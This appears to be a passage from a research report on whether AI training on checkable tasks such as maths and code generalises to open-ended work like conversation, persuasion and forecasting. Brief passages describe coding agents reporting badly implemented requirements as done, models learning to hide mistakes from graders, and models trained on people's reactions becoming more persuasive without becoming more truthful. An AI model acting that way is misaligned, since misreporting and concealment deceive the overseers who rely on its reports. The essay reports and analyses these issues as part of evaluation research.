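Both studies used tests with definite answers, which most requests to a chatbot lack. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether training on questions with checkable answers also improves responses to open-ended requests. Earlier comparisons had usually changed the training questions and the source of the reward at once. Yin and colleagues varied them separately, using the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts in every run.

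The prompts were competition mathematics problems, web questions in many subjects (mostly science and engineering), or ordinary chat requests. The reward came from either a verifier, which automatically checks the final answer, or a reward model. Chat requests have no reference answers, so they could only be used with the reward model. The table shows the main results for Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter base model. The AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores show how often a judging model picks the tested model's answer over a fixed competitor's.

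| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

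Training only on competition mathematics, with no reward for tone, helpfulness or clear explanation, raised the model's score on AlpacaEval, which tests answers to everyday requests, from 4.3 to 29.9. Training on chat raised it to 61.2, so mathematics produced 45% of the gain that chat training did. The share was 71% on Arena-Hard, and 43% on AlpacaEval with a base model twice as large. Practice at mathematics improves conversation, but the improvement levels off well below what direct practice achieves.

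Longer training does not seem to close the gap. The runs' AlpacaEval scores had diverged by the fifth of 15 passes through the prompts and stayed apart. General-Reasoner-4B, another group's model of the same size, was trained with a verifier on about 230,000 web questions, 46 times as many prompts as these runs used, and scored only 30.3.

One informal guess is that indirect training works but needs 3 to 10 times as many samples as training on the skill itself. These results fit that guess only up to a point. The model scored 34.8 on AlpacaEval with 1,000 chat prompts and 35.1 with 5,000 web questions and a verifier, so indirect training needed five times as many prompts to reach about the same score. It also needed four times as many training steps. The guess does not hold for higher scores, since even 230,000 web questions did not bring the model close to the score it reached with 5,000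 chat prompts.

The sizes of these gains depend on the judge. Yin and colleagues rejudged three of the runs with a second model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. On AlpacaEval, it gave 8.9 to the copy trained on mathematics and 21.9 to the one trained on chat. The order is the same, but if this stricter judge is right, mathematics training raised the score by at most 8.9 points instead of 25.6. Chat training may also have an unfair advantage, because the reward model and the judge could give high scores to the same kind of answer. The chat copy still led on Arena-Hard by 77.0 to 62.8 after a correction for length and formatting, so a preference for long or heavily formatted answers does not fully explain its lead.

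Surprisingly, chat training improved scores in the mathematics and code columns nearly as much as mathematics training did, although the reward model was never given a correct answer. Mathematics training with the verifier still did better on the hardest contest problems, from AIME (14.3% against 11.7%), and on MBPP, a second set of programming tasks (61.1% against 56.4%). Even so, most of the improvement seems to come from reinforcement learning of almost any kind. The base model had already learned much mathematics and programming from text, and a little practice at answering questions made it use that knowledge better.

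Yin and colleagues used MATH-500 to check whether the copies had merely learned to present their answers correctly. Badly formatted answers to correctly reasoned problems were rare even before training, at 1.8%, while reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20% in the mathematics and chat runs. When given up to 32 attempts, the copies also solved more AIME problems at least once, which suggests they had gained more than consistency.

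If almost any reinforcement learning brings out what a base model already knows, this may explain some of the improvement in conversation. Mathematics practice would then have taught the model less about conversation than the rise in its AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9 suggests. Training a copy of the base model to imitate 5,000 example conversations instead lowered the score to 2.6.

### Two larger experiments by companies

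Academic groups can rarely afford to train large models, so evidence at a larger scale comes mostly from companies with an interest in the result. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 309 billion parameters, of which 15 billion are active for any one token. Xiaomi publishes the model for anyone to use and competes with other developers for recognition. It trained a version of the model as a coding agent in about 120,000 environments, built mostly from real GitHub issues. It reports that this training also improved other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning, and concludes that training agents develops "broadly transferable problem-solving capabilities".

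This would be strong evidence for hypothesis G (progress is general), but the report's only support for the claim is a chart of scores during training. It describes no control run, such as a copy of the model given the same amount of reinforcement learning on something else. A control matters here because, based on Yin and colleagues' results, chat training would have improved mathematics and code too.

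Other parts of the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* fit hypothesis B (developers build competence domain by domain) better. Xiaomi trained separate specialists for coding, search, other tools, mathematics, general reasoning and safety, then trained one model to learn from all of them. It did this partly because improving one skill tended to make others worse, which it calls a "see-saw" effect. The report lists the best teacher for each benchmark. On GPQA Diamond and two other tests of broad knowledge and reasoning, the best teacher was the student model itself, before it had learned from the specialists. If coding practice had greatly improved general reasoning, the coding specialist would probably have been the best teacher on at least one of these tests.

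Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) give much more detail about an even larger model in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. They work at Surge AI, which sells training data and tasks to AI developers, and they used the company's own tasks, so a good result also helps Surge market its products. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 1,700 expert-written tasks. In 1,000 of them, the model changed an existing program, and in the other 700 it produced something by typing commands in a terminal. The reward was the share of hidden checks that passed, but it dropped to zero if the model broke anything that had worked before.

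The model was then tested on six coding benchmarks that shared no tasks with the training data. The p-value is the probability that, if the training had no effect, the difference would be at least as large as the one observed.

| Benchmark | Solved before | Solved after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 439 of 731 | 474 of 731 | 0.059 |
| DeepSWE | 35 of 113 | 49 of 113 | 0.055 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 60 of 89 | 73 of 89 | 0.028 |
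| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1 of 74 | 8 of 66 | 0.010 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0 of 66 | 5 of 66 | 0.029 |
| SWE-Marathon | 1 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 0.089 |

All six scores rose, but only the three Terminal-Bench gains are individually significant at the 5% level, and Terminal-Bench 4 is a revision of Terminal-Bench 3. Surge AI ran each benchmark once. For DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1, the score before training comes from a public leaderboard. In Surge AI's own test, the model solved only 30 DeepSWE tasks before training. Using that score instead would make the DeepSWE gain clearly significant too. Across the five independent sets of tasks, the average gain is 7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 to 11.

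The model is unlikely to have simply adapted to one style of test. Four of the benchmarks appeared after Surge AI had collected its training tasks. Two of the tests used a harness that the model had not been trained with. SWE-Marathon tasks involve building complete systems, which can take an agent many hours, and none of the training tasks were that long.

Mehta and colleagues think the model learned "a way of finishing work" more than new knowledge. On DeepSWE, half of the untrained model's failed attempts passed at least 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In one task with 20 requirements, it built nearly everything but put two functions in the wrong place and failed 16 of 137 tests. After training, it put them in the right place and passed all 137. It also wrote tests based on the request instead of its own code, and was more careful not to break existing features.

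If these habits are real, they might transfer to many kinds of work, since a lawyer or an event planner also has to meet every requirement and check the result. The agents in SWE-CoWork's simulated software company often failed at this, implementing requirements badly and then reporting them as done. But Mehta and colleagues mainly read attempts at tasks that the model had failed before training and solved afterwards. Those tasks will show improvement even if the model got worse at others. They also tested only programming and related technical tasks.

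They do cite earlier work by their group on transfer in the opposite direction. Training a model on long office tasks, none of them software engineering, raised its score on SWE-bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3%. Yin and colleagues' chat training also improved mathematics and code, and Hu and colleagues' knowledge-intensive training improved mathematics. In these studies, gains seem to transfer to the favourable domains more easily than from them. This supports the view that coding progress is a sign of broad ability, since some of that progress may come from training on other work, but it does not show that more coding practice would improve the other work.

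### Why the results differ

Huan's and Hu's groups seem to disagree most sharply. Both used RLVR on mathematics, but Huan's found broad gains and Hu's found losses. The most likely reason is that their models had been trained differently beforehand. Huan's model, Qwen3-14B-Base, had only learned to predict text, so RLVR could teach it to answer questions properly, which helps on almost any test. Hu's small model had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so it had probably made most of those gains. Hu's Llama model, which Meta had trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length, fell in between, with a small gain outside mathematics. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and they also differ in size and original training data.

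If this explanation is right, the first round of reinforcement learning improves other skills much more than later rounds do. The leading companies' current models have been through many rounds, so the effect of further mathematics training on them may be closer to its effect on Hu's small model than on Huan's. Kimi K2.7 Code is a partial counterexample, because it was already a finished product when Surge AI began to train it and it still improved, though in the domain where it had practised.

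The effect of size is harder to separate from the other differences. Hu and colleagues compared models from the same families and found that larger ones gained more inside the training domain relative to their gains outside it. Yin and colleagues found almost the same share of transfer at 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Among Huan and colleagues' published SFT models, the larger versions showed less damage. One model's index on non-reasoning tasks was −166% with 7 billion parameters and −37% with 32 billion. Larger models may therefore lose less to forgetting but not gain more from transfer.

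Task similarity matters in every study. Training on mathematics helped most with science questions and code, where a solution also consists of many exact steps. It did little for healthcare exams in Huan and colleagues' experiment and nothing for law, finance and medicine in Hu and colleagues' comparison. Open-ended conversation improved more than this pattern would predict, perhaps because a base model is so bad at it that almost any useful training helps. Conversation also relies on general habits, such as answering the question and then stopping, and rarely requires specialist facts.

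The training method adds to these differences. SFT on mathematics damaged skills that RLVR on the same problems preserved or improved, at least with the settings Huan and colleagues used. Within reinforcement learning, Yin and colleagues found that replacing the verifier with a reward model made little difference to conversational skill with mathematics prompts (34.3 against 29.9 on AlpacaEval), but a larger one with web questions (47.8 against 35.1). Correct answers to a mathematics problem differ little in quality, so even a grader that judges quality well adds little to the training.

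The evidence, which fits neither G nor B completely, suggests that the first practice in one domain improves many skills, while later gains stay closer to the tasks that the model practised. Mathematics practice improved conversation and answers to science questions, which it should not have done if competence came strictly domain by domain. But it improved conversation much less than direct training did and did not raise scores in medicine and law, as we would expect if training improved one broad ability.

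### What remains untested on the largest models

None of the five studies shows how much of a leading model's skill at legal or managerial work comes from its training in mathematics and code. The controlled experiments that tested other kinds of work used models with at most 14 billion parameters. Surge AI trained a model with a trillion parameters but tested it only on programming and similar technical work. Xiaomi also used a large model and tested it more broadly, but did not include a control run.

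The academic experiments were also very short compared with industrial training. In each of Yin and colleagues' main runs, the model made about 61,000 attempts, around 1% of the 5.3 million used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Their model could write at most about 3,000 tokens per answer, and they did not test it on long agentic tasks. Much longer training might produce habits that help in more domains, such as rechecking its work. It might also specialise the model further, as the growing gap in Hu and colleagues' experiment suggests.

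A better experiment would start with three copies of a leading company's model, taken just before its reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. The first copy would receive that training, the second would receive the same amount of reinforcement learning on ordinary requests, and the third would train directly on a professional task, such as reviewing contracts. Lawyers would then grade contract reviews from all three without knowing which copy wrote each one. The second copy's results would show how much reinforcement learning of any kind helps, and the third's would show how much direct training adds.

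AI developers could run much of this experiment at modest cost because they routinely save copies of their models during training. Surge AI's run on the trillion-parameter model used 64 graphics processors, far fewer than the large developers own. Outsiders can only compare the finished models, which also differ in other ways.

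## Whether AI is improving at work that has no automatic check

Comparing finished models can show whether AI is getting better at work that no program can grade, though not where a skill came from. People who argue about progress on such work often mean different things. Some mean that models are worse at it than at programming, and others that models are improving at it more slowly or will stop improving at a lower level.

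Suppose that models have a time horizon of 100 minutes in programming and 2 minutes in event planning. If the event-planning horizon doubles every four months, it will reach 100 minutes in just under two years, but if it doubles every 20 months, it will take more than nine years. We therefore can't tell from a poor score today how long the gap will last. A short time horizon that grows quickly is compatible with hypothesis G (progress is general), since some work is harder. Slow growth wherever automatic checks are missing would fit hypothesis B (developers build competence domain by domain) better.

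### Anthropic's single curve and Ord's doubts

*When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 essay about AI speeding up its own development, says that every capability Anthropic can measure has followed the same curve, and that the curve has not yet bent. Anthropic includes "squishier" capabilities such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks.

Anthropic's staff used its coding agent, Claude Code, on problems without a clear specification, such as finding out why a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. In these sessions, the agent's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model graded the sessions and counted one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. The rate could also have risen because engineers learned which problems to hand over.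 And a task like fixing the crashes is still fairly easy to check, because an engineer can soon see whether they have stopped.

Another Anthropic test comes closer to measuring judgement alone. The company found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the tested model or the researcher had chosen better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 moments, each percentage has a standard error of a little over 4 points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

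Anthropic had picked moments at which the researchers went wrong, so these percentages do not mean that the models had better judgement than the researchers. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This suggests that the judge does not automatically prefer AI suggestions, though it might still favour the style of newer Claude models over that of older ones.

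Anthropic accepts that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals, and that current training methods may be unable to change this. But it suggests that AI may eventually acquire "research taste", the judgement of which problems matter and which results to trust, as it did the ability to explain jokes.

The opposing view is that models improve less at tasks without automatic checks, and may level off lower. According to Wiblin's summary of an interview with the philosopher Toby Ord, apparent progress on these tasks may be misleading because models have become better at avoiding mistakes that people can detect. Their answers may be getting vaguer and harder to disprove instead of more accurate. Ord also doubts that models can produce rare creative ideas like those that opened up new approaches to AI, such as connectionism, which computes with networks of simple units. He thinks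 they may manage "hill climbing", or making many small improvements towards a goal.

Anthropic responds to this kind of objection by arguing that such ideas arrive years apart and that most progress in AI comes in small steps. If so, AI research could speed up a great deal even if models never acquired good judgement. But this argument is not evidence that models' judgement is improving.

### Growth rates in different domains

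METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used published scores on nine benchmarks to estimate whether the trend in time horizons holds outside software. On programming, contest mathematics and science questions, models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months. Their horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast, which put models around two years behind on these tasks. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

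Computer use has since made up much of this gap, which shows that a domain that starts far behind can catch up quickly. The OSWorld benchmark consists of simple desktop tasks that take people about two minutes each. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* reported that the best systems scored a little over 40%, compared with about 73% for people. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which introduces a harder successor, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on a later version of the original test by June 2026.

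A program grades the OSWorld tasks, however, and METR says that benchmark tasks in general nearly always take little effort to score and are therefore easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. Its comparison covers many domains but hardly any work that lacks an automatic check. METR does not know whether models lag on real tasks by a constant factor or are also improving at them more slowly. Self-driving, the only domain it measured without a benchmark, improved the most slowly, though the limited computers in cars may be part of the reason. The benchmarks barely tested the main skills of managers and nurses, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

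*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR updates its estimates, still describes the trends in other domains as similar but at different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

### Work that people grade

Human graders can assess work that programs cannot, but they are slow and expensive. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used human graders to test agents on 240 freelance projects, including architecture, product design, video and data analysis. For most projects, a freelancer sold the researchers the client's brief, the input files and the finished work from a past job. The median project had taken the freelancer 11.5 hours.

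Trained evaluators and subject experts compared the agent's files with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as the commissioned work. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried a detailed checklist for each project, but found that work, particularly in design, could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

In October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work for 2.5% of the projects, or about six of them. Several generations of models have come out since, so the figure is a poor guide to what agents can do now. The evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, but agreement is easy when almost everything fails. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of the projects would agree 95% of the time, so the high agreement is little evidence of how reliable the evaluators were on borderline work.

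Models did much better at professional work on OpenAI's GDPval. According to Mazeika and colleagues, it showed that models were close to human parity on tasks common to many professions, such as writing, web searches and administrative work. They object that it does not measure whether an agent can complete a whole project. Good writing has no automatic check either, so the lack of a check cannot explain why models did so much better on one test than on the other. The size of the job probably matters more, because a client may reject a whole project over one bad part.

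Agents also struggle with long jobs whose results a program can mostly check. *OSWorld 2.0* has 108 computer tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim using receipts, bank records and an earlier report, and a new email changes the task while the agent is working. The grader runs an average of 27 checks per task on the final state of the files and websites. Programs carry out most of the checks. A language model handles the rest by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email suits its context, and its answers account for 11.5% of the total score.

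In the table, full completion is the share of tasks that passed every check, and the partial score is the average credit over all tasks.

| Model | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% |

Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8 overstates how close it came on unfinished tasks. Completed tasks contribute 20.6 of those points. The other 34.2 come from the 79.4% of tasks it did not finish, on which it averaged only 43%. The partial score and the completion rate can also rank models differently. GPT-5.5 earned slightly more partial credit than Claude Opus 4.7 but finished fewer tasks.

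The agents usually failed because they lost track of constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, or did not verify their work. They seldom failed because they could not click the right button or write the code. Coding agents had similar trouble in SWE-CoWork's simulated software company. Long tasks with scattered information seem to be hard for agents whether or not a program can check the result.

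These results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and comparing them with later ones takes some care because the judge and the simulated user can differ between runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled both roles in the original tests, judging only the model-graded items, whereas *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a run in which one Qwen model was the agent, the judge and the user.

### Progress below the pass mark

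If nearly all attempts fail, a pass-or-fail score can stay close to zero while the attempts get much better. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also had evaluators compare pairs of agents' work, and these comparisons showed steady improvement. They turned the results into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. With the human rating fixed at 1,000, the share of projects that an agent completes acceptably is:

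share completed = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((1000 − rating) ÷ 400))

Suppose the first generation of agents has a rating of 0 and each later generation scores 300 points higher than the one before. The share completed rises from 0.3% to 1.7%, then to 9% and 36%. Someone who looked only at this share would see almost no change between the first two generations and a sudden leap between the last two, even though the rating rose equally each time.

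An informal experiment found a similar pattern in a real research task. A researcher asked 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an experiment from *AI Safety via Debate*, a 2018 paper by Irving, Christiano and Amodei. In the paper's experiment, a small program called the judge tries to recognise a handwritten digit from only six of its pixels. Two automated debaters take turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one supporting the true digit and the other a false one. To reproduce this, a model has to write code that trains the judge and lets the debaters search for good moves.

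The researcher gave each model three attempts and counted how many of 14 requirements each attempt met. On a pass-or-fail basis, almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. GPT-3 quickly lost track of the task. GPT-4 still got neither the search nor the debate right, while one of o1's three attempts contained a proper version of both. GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote code that looked mostly correct but had subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the debaters cooperate. Most attempts by GPT-5 and its successors reproduced the experiment, including all three by GPT-5.6.

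The researcher also argues that this task would have looked impossible to grade automatically in 2023, because the attempts were too bad for any check to separate the better from the worse. This fits how reinforcement learning works, since a model learns nothing from a group of attempts with equal scores. Once some attempts are partly right, their scores on the same 14 requirements can differ. So a task can seem uncheckable partly because models are still too weak at it.

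But this test used one task, mostly programming, with three attempts per model. The researcher could list the task's requirements because the original paper describes the experiment, whereas nobody can write such a list for choosing a good research question. Newer models may also have seen the paper or code based on it during training. The test shows that pass-or-fail results can hide steady progress, but it is weak evidence that models are steadily improving at research judgement.

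### Persuasion

No program can check whether an argument will change a particular person's mind, but researchers can ask the person for their opinion before and after hearing it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that did this with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers used general-purpose models, including versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, and instructed them to persuade with information.

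The human opponents included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, were paid to prepare and could earn bonuses. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a non-political topic, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. Some of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap to 4.1 points.

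The AI's advantage came largely from how much it could write. It wrote messages of almost 300 words in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Even with those limits, it matched some of the best debaters in the world at a skill that has no automatic check.

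In the fourth experiment, AI and professional fundraisers each tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence. The effects on both opinions and donations faded. Five to ten months after the policy discussions, AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

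The experiments measure how persuasive AI is, not how quickly it is improving, but older research allows a rough comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2021 system that could not match professional debaters and a 2023 review that found AI no more persuasive than people on average. AI has evidently become much more persuasive since then.

This is good evidence against the view that models improve only where a program can check the result, but it does not distinguish between hypotheses G and B. AI developers have long trained models to produce answers that people like, which may have helped the models learn to persuade them. Developers could also train models directly for persuasion, using the change in people's opinions as the reward. Hackenburg and colleagues withhold most of their transcripts partly because transcripts labelled with how much people's opinions changed could be used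 for this training.

In the same experiments, the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were largely unable to tell which claims were false. A model graded and trained on their reactions could therefore become more persuasive without becoming more truthful. Ord has a similar worry, that answers are becoming harder to fault instead of more accurate.

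### Forecasting

Forecasts have definite answers, but the forecaster may have to wait months for them. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this delay by replaying past events. It gives an agent 330 questions about events from January to March 2026, after the agent's training data ends. The agent can search the news up to a simulated date, revise its forecasts and move on to the next day. The questions are not multiple-choice, so a language model decides whether a predicted outcome matches the true one.

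The agent can spread its probability over up to five outcomes. Its score on a question is:

score = 1 − sum of (probability given to an outcome − 1 if it happened, or 0 if not)²

The sum covers the outcomes that the agent listed, plus the actual outcome if the agent didn't list it. Full confidence in the right answer scores 1, full confidence in a wrong one scores −1, and giving no forecast scores 0. In an example from Goel and colleagues, GPT-5.5 forecast who would become Nepal's prime minister, giving Balendra Shah 34% and four others 18%, 12%, 8% and 5%. That forecast scores about 0.51 if Shah wins and −0.17 if the winner is not on the list.

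GPT-5.5 did best, ranking the correct outcome as most likely on 25% of questions. In the standard harnesses, the models with openly published weights had negative average scores, which is worse than making no forecasts. The 25% is hard to interpret alone because nobody can foresee every event. GPT-5.5 was ahead of betting markets on some questions, including the winner of the Super Bowl, but far behind them on the Grammy awards and a British by-election.

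The Chinese model GLM-5.2 did clearly better than its predecessor, GLM-5.1, on tests in the favourable domains. A table in AlphaNeural's *GLM 5.2* shows a rise from 82.6% to 92.5% on a mathematics contest from February 2026, and from 58.4% to 62.1% on SWE-bench Pro. On FutureSim, which tests forecasting, an informal comparison reportedly found GLM-5.2 no better than GLM-5.1. That result would bear directly on whether gains in favourable domains carry over to forecasting, but the published FutureSim results include only GLM-5.1, so readers cannot see how close the two models were or how many runs the comparison used.

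If the comparison is right, it fits hypothesis B. GPT-5.5's much higher score shows that GLM-5.1 had room to improve, so the limits of what anyone can predict would not explain the result. *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model* describes a similar pattern, in which GLM-5.2 did worse on benchmarks that were harder for developers to target, though it was still the best open model. The article also suggests that GLM-5.2 may have learned heavily from Claude's answers, and says that models trained this way tend to generalise poorly. In that case, the result would be better evidence about imitation than about practice on checkable tasks. GLM-5.1 also revised its forecasts less often than any other model in the test, so part of its weakness may come from this habit, which GLM-5.2 may have kept.

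Developers could use replays of this kind for training, since they can restart them and score them automatically. They could avoid contamination by using only events from after a model's training data ends. But each run takes a lot of compute. The agents in FutureSim read more than 10 million tokens and used their tools 500 to 4,000 or more times. Forecasting is therefore resettable and rewardable, two of Karpathy's conditions for practice, but far from efficient.

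### How bad grading distorts the trend

Work that is hard to grade in training is also hard to grade in a test, so slow progress on a benchmark may partly reflect poor measurement. Suppose that a grader gives the wrong verdict on 20% of attempts, at random. If the true success rate is *p*, the measured rate is:

measured rate = 0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*)

If a grader misjudges a random 20% of answers, a rise in true success from 20% to 60% is measured as a rise from 32% to 56%, so a 40-point gain looks like 24. A perfect model would score 80%. Random grading errors alone can therefore make a skill seem to improve more slowly and level off lower, which is the pattern sceptics describe in tasks that lack automatic checks.

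Grading errors that favour the model can make it appear to improve when it has not. Suppose that true success stays at 40%, but the model learns to hide its mistakes, so the share of bad answers that the grader accepts rises from 10% to 40%. The measured success rate then climbs from 46% to 64%. Ord is concerned that something like this is happening. Anthropic's figures for open-ended tasks could be inflated in this way because a Claude model judges success, and human graders who cannot spot false claims would be no more reliable.

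Test designers also tend to leave out the work that is hardest to grade. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require contact with a client and projects whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. So even their human-graded test covers the easier-to-grade part of freelance work.

Part of the levelling-off is probably real. Yin and colleagues found that training a small model on mathematics improved its conversation less than training it directly on conversation did. The same judge scored all the copies of the model, so random errors by the judge would not explain their order. But this result concerns only transfer from mathematics training, and developers of leading models also train them directly on conversation and other work without automatic checks.

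There is fairly good evidence that models are improving at work that has no automatic check, but poor evidence about how fast. Anthropic's claim of a single curve requires a common scale for both kinds of work, and a 13-point gain in choosing the next research step can't be directly compared with a doubling of the time horizon in software. The claim that models improve more slowly at work without an automatic check has the same problem. To compare the rates, researchers could have experts time themselves on both kinds of work, then grade old and new models' attempts together without knowing which model produced which. Grading them together matters because experts' standards may rise as they get used to better work.

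## Having a skill and being able to learn a new one

A test score measures how well a system does a task, not how the system acquired that skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) argued that scores are poor evidence of intelligence because developers can reach almost any level of skill by building knowledge of the task into the system or by giving it unlimited practice.

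His extreme example is a lookup table that stores a good response to every situation in its data. In a new situation, it uses the response to the most similar stored situation. With enough data from a video game, the table could play that game very well, but no amount of extra data from the game would help it play another.

Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and could probably have used the same ability to learn something else. If a machine became good at chess in a different way, we can't assume it could have learned something else too.

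### Skill, prior knowledge and experience

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring new skills over some range of tasks. In simplified form, each task contributes:

skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks, weighted by how much we value each one.

Chollet measures the last three quantities against the shortest program that would do the task well enough. Prior knowledge is the share of that program that the system contains before it practises. Experience is the relevant information that the system gains from practice, excluding repetition of what it already knows. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the program that would still be missing even if you had both the starting system and the simplest behaviour that is perfect during practice. If that behaviour is also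 good enough in the test, the difficulty is zero and the task contributes nothing.

Suppose two systems master the same puzzle, so skill is 1 for both. The first starts with 20% of the solution, gets another 20% from examples and works out the remaining 60%. Its contribution is 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 0.2), or 1.5. The second has trained on thousands of similar puzzles. It starts with 80%, gets 10% from the examples and works out the remaining 10%, so its contribution is 0.1 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.11. An ordinary test would give both systems the same score, but under Chollet's definition the contribution of the less prepared system is more than 13 times as large.

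Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because there is no general way to find the shortest program for a task. The formula is more useful as a guide to what a test should control. Chollet does not claim that his definition is the only valid one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to it.

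### Deep Blue and AlphaZero

In 1973 the computer scientist Allen Newell wrote that chess involves planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, and researchers hoped that a program would need them to play well. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 without most of these abilities. Programs of this type evaluated positions by features that grandmasters had helped to design, and used many chess-specific tricks to search through possible moves. In Chollet's terms, Deep Blue's skill came almost entirely from prior knowledge that its makers had built in.

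AlphaZero got its skill from practice. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used one learning method for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. They gave it the rules of each game and kept nearly all the settings the same. AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, and drew the rest. It won 90 of 100 against the champion shogi program.

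However, AlphaZero's general learning method produced systems as narrow as Deep Blue. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy from scratch for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well. Each copy also needed an enormous amount of practice. The chess copy trained on 44 million games, whereas a person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000.

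Success in a favourable domain is evidence about the method, but a single success shows only that the method works in that domain. AlphaZero's success in three games is better evidence of generality, but only across domains that have the exact rules for simulating play and the clear result that its method needed. In 2019, Chollet knew of no use for AlphaZero outside board games. None of the three successes is evidence that a copy trained on one game could do anything else. As in the olympiad dispute, a general method is enough for hypothesis B (developers build competence domain by domain), but not for hypothesis G (progress is general).

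Language models are harder to classify. A single network can write programs, proofs and letters, so the trained system is clearly broad. But it may be broad because its training covered all these kinds of work, in which case it might still be bad at learning something the training left out.

### How the ARC-AGI tests try to measure learning

Chollet designed a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to test for this ability. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule, such as "complete the symmetrical pattern", turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and every cell in the answer must be right.

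Chollet designed the puzzles to control each quantity in the formula. They rely only on ideas that people seem to be born with, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry, so that people and machines start with similar prior knowledge. The small number of examples limits experience. Each puzzle has its own rule, and Chollet kept 200 private so that developers could not prepare for them.

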